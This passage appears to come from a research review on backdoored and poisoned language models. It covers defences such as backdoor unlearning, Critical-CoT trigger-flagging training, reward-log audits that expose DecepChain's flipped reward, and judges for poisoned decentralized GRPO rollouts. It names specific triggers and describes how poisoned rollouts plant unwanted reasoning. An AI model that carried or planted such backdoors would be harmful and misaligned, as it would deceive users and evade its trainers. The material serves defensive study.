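Huang and colleagues focused mainly on a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor and then trains it away, hoping the original disappears with it. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. In some other cases, the original trigger survived but now set off the behaviour the defender had planted. Training away the second backdoor then removed most of what was left.

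They compared two ways of doing that last step. In one, the agent completed the user's task, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the agent announced that it had seen a trigger and then declined to act on it, and the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The runs are too few to rank the two methods with confidence. But the second method left the agent's recognition of the defender's trigger intact. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that now behaved normally.

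Backdoors were harder to remove when one model had several. With up to four installed together, the defender's own backdoor removed only about 36% of them. Directly unlearning one known backdoor in a set still removed 52 of 60 others. That result is encouraging for an examiner who has found one trigger and suspects more, but all these figures come from backdoors that made one model perform fixed actions, and nobody has tried the method on backdoors that cause wrong reasoning.

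### Teaching a model to ignore triggers

*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) trains a model to point out a suspicious phrase and then answer as if it weren't there. It assumes a defender who can change the weights but doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or what its trigger is.

They made the training data from GSM8K, MATH and CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. They inserted one of about 50 made-up triggers into each question at a random position and asked a clean model, Qwen3-14B, to find the intrusive phrase, say that it would ignore it, and solve the problem. A separate set covered BadChain, with a worked example containing a malicious step. They left the instructions to look for a backdoor out of the final training data so that the defended model would learn to look for one unprompted. Half of the examples were clean, and about 1,000 in total were enough.

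Training had two stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught the defensive responses, but it made the model overcautious. GPT-OSS-20B flagged 13.4% of clean prompts, and its clean accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. The second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta^{\pm} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{\pm}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{\pm}\mid x)}$$

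Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\Delta^{\pm}$ measures how much more likely each response is than under a frozen reference model. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The rejected response contained the malicious step when the prompt was triggered and was a false alarm when the prompt was clean. After this stage, the false-alarm rate was 1.0% and clean accuracy was back to 91.7%.

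The next table shows the results against a backdoor planted by fine-tuning. The attack columns give the share of triggered responses that contain the malicious step, and the accuracy columns give results on GSM8K. All figures are percentages. The clean accuracies come from models without a planted backdoor, so they show how much the defence alone reduces accuracy.

| Model | Attack, undefended | Attack, defended | Triggered accuracy, defended | Clean accuracy, before → after defence |
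|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.91 | 0.61 | 72.4 | 93.9 → 91.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 83.84 | 0.32 | 38.2 | 43.4 → 42.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.94 | 0.59 | 91.7 | 97.5 → 96.8 |

The defence lowers clean accuracy by one or two points, far less than the attack can. The attacker's fine-tuning had already reduced GPT-OSS-20B's clean accuracy to 74.4%, and the defence lowered it further to 72.8%.

The main tests used the triggers "@_@" and "In arcane parlance". Truong and Le describe these as unseen in training, but they also give both as examples of the triggers they trained on. If they did train on both, the results are weaker evidence about unknown triggers than they appear. The defence also worked against BadChain with the trigger "In your opinion", which is better evidence because the paper doesn't list that trigger among its training examples.

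The tests covered only two attacks, BadChain and a modified version of an attack called BALD. Both add a recognisable step, such as multiplying the right answer by 2.1. The tests did not include DecepChain, which adds no such step. Its trigger, "What do you think?", happens to be one of the phrases in the defensive training set, so a fair test would require removing it from that set first.

The DPO stage might help, because when two responses begin with the same words, the probabilities of those words cancel in $\Delta^+ - \Delta^-$ and the loss depends only on what follows. A defender who knew the trigger could take a triggered question and pair a right solution with a wrong one that is identical up to the mistake. This would concentrate the training on the point where the reasoning goes wrong, which ordinary fine-tuning mostly neglects.

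### What a training team can check

All these repairs are uncertain, so it is better to keep the backdoor out of the model. DecepChain's flipped reward requires a reward program that treats some prompts differently, and the training team can spot this far more easily than someone who downloads the trained model.

A program that marks mathematics answers needs only the response and the known answer. If the team doesn't give it the question, it can't search the prompt for a phrase. A second person should approve any change to the program, and each training run should record which version it used. The answer key needs the same protection, since a sound program also rewards wrong answers if the key is corrupted.

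Reward logs are a second defence if they record more than the average reward. Suppose half the prompts contain the trigger, the model has the same accuracies on GSM8K as the finished 1.5B model, and every triggered response passes the format check. A wrong triggered answer earns 1.0 and a correct one earns 0.2. An independent program marks the same rollouts again.

| Prompts | Mean reward in the log | Answers actually correct |
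|---|---|---|
| Without the phrase | 0.83 | 83.15% |
| With the phrase | 0.99 | 0.80% |
| All | 0.91 | 41.98% |

Splitting the log by group reveals prompts on which the model gets nearly full marks with almost no correct answers. Someone who watched only the overall average of 0.91 would miss this and think that training was going well.

The team can make this split without knowing the trigger phrase. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the second program would find about 496 wrong answers that had earned full reward. An untampered run would have none, apart from marking errors. All of those prompts would end in "What do you think?", so the team could read the trigger from the log instead of recovering it from the weights.

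Comparing average rewards between groups is less reliable than marking the answers again. Early on, when the model ignores the trigger and solves 85% of all questions, clean prompts earn 0.85 on average and triggered ones 0.32, a gap that should raise suspicion. But the triggered average rises as the model learns the backdoor, and it matches a clean average of 0.83 when the model gets about 79% of triggered questions wrong.

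Records of where the data came from would expose the same attack earlier. GSM8K is public, so comparing the training questions with the original would show that somebody had added the same sentence to about 3,700 of them. Checking the 210 fine-tuning examples against the answer key would show that 105 were wrong, and that these were the ones with the phrase. The team should also record which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) each run started from and who produced it, since training on clean data may leave an earlier backdoor in place.

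Checking only the reward program is not enough. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) left the reward program intact and poisoned under 2% of the training data, which planted a backdoor that bypasses the model's safety training.

Before release, the team can test common phrases on both the new model and the checkpoint it was trained from. If a phrase lowers accuracy only in the new model, the cause is probably in the latest round of training. None of these checks works if the attacker also controls the logs and the tests, as Shen and colleagues assume. They are useful against a single insider or a compromised component, but only if someone else holds the records.

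### When strangers supply the rollouts

Some projects run GRPO across computers owned by different people. Each participant generates rollouts and shares the text, then scores everyone's rollouts and updates its own copy of the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested what happens when one in four participants is malicious.

The malicious participant couldn't reverse anyone else's reward, so rollouts with wrong answers would get no reward. It therefore shared rollouts with correct answers and unwanted text in the reasoning, such as a stray phrase or the claim that 2 + 2 = 5. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the honest models learned the unwanted text along with the solution. The attack used no trigger, and the honest models picked up the behaviour for all prompts.

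The first defence checks token probabilities. If all participants hold the same model and sample each token from the model's 50 most likely candidates, an honest rollout can't contain a token outside those 50. The check stopped the stray phrase and an attack that inserted a suspicious code library. It did not stop the false equation, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =". It also failed against needlessly long solutions, which the attacker had sampled from the model. The method doesn't suit networks whose members train different models.

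The second defence uses a separate model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to judge each rollout, and multiplies the usual reward by 0 if the judge finds something malicious and by 1 otherwise. This stopped the phrase and the code library completely. The false equation spread for about 50 rounds of training before the honest models unlearned it. Long solutions also got past this defence, and Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting their length.

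The judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether it reasoned before giving a verdict. The table shows the percentage of rollouts each judge accepted.

| Judge | False equation | Stray phrase | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, reasons first | 1.54 | 3.75 | 74.75 |
| 14B, verdict only | 19.44 | 86 | 95 |
| 7B, reasons first | 7.4 | 38 | 83.2 |
| 32B, reasons first | 1.23 | 37 | 96 |

The most effective defence also rejected a quarter of good solutions. The largest judge accepted nearly all the good ones but often missed the stray phrase, perhaps because it mainly checked the mathematics. Letting the models in training judge each other's rollouts worked poorly.

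A judge of this kind might also make a flipped reward favour correct answers. On a triggered prompt in DecepChain, a correct answer that passes the format check still earns 0.2. If an accurate judge's score multiplied the whole reward, wrong answers would earn 0 and correct ones would score highest. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, even that small gap would push the model towards correct answers as strongly as a larger one. But a wrong solution that the judge accepted could earn 1.0, more than any correct answer, so training would favour the errors that the judge misses. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to either defence.
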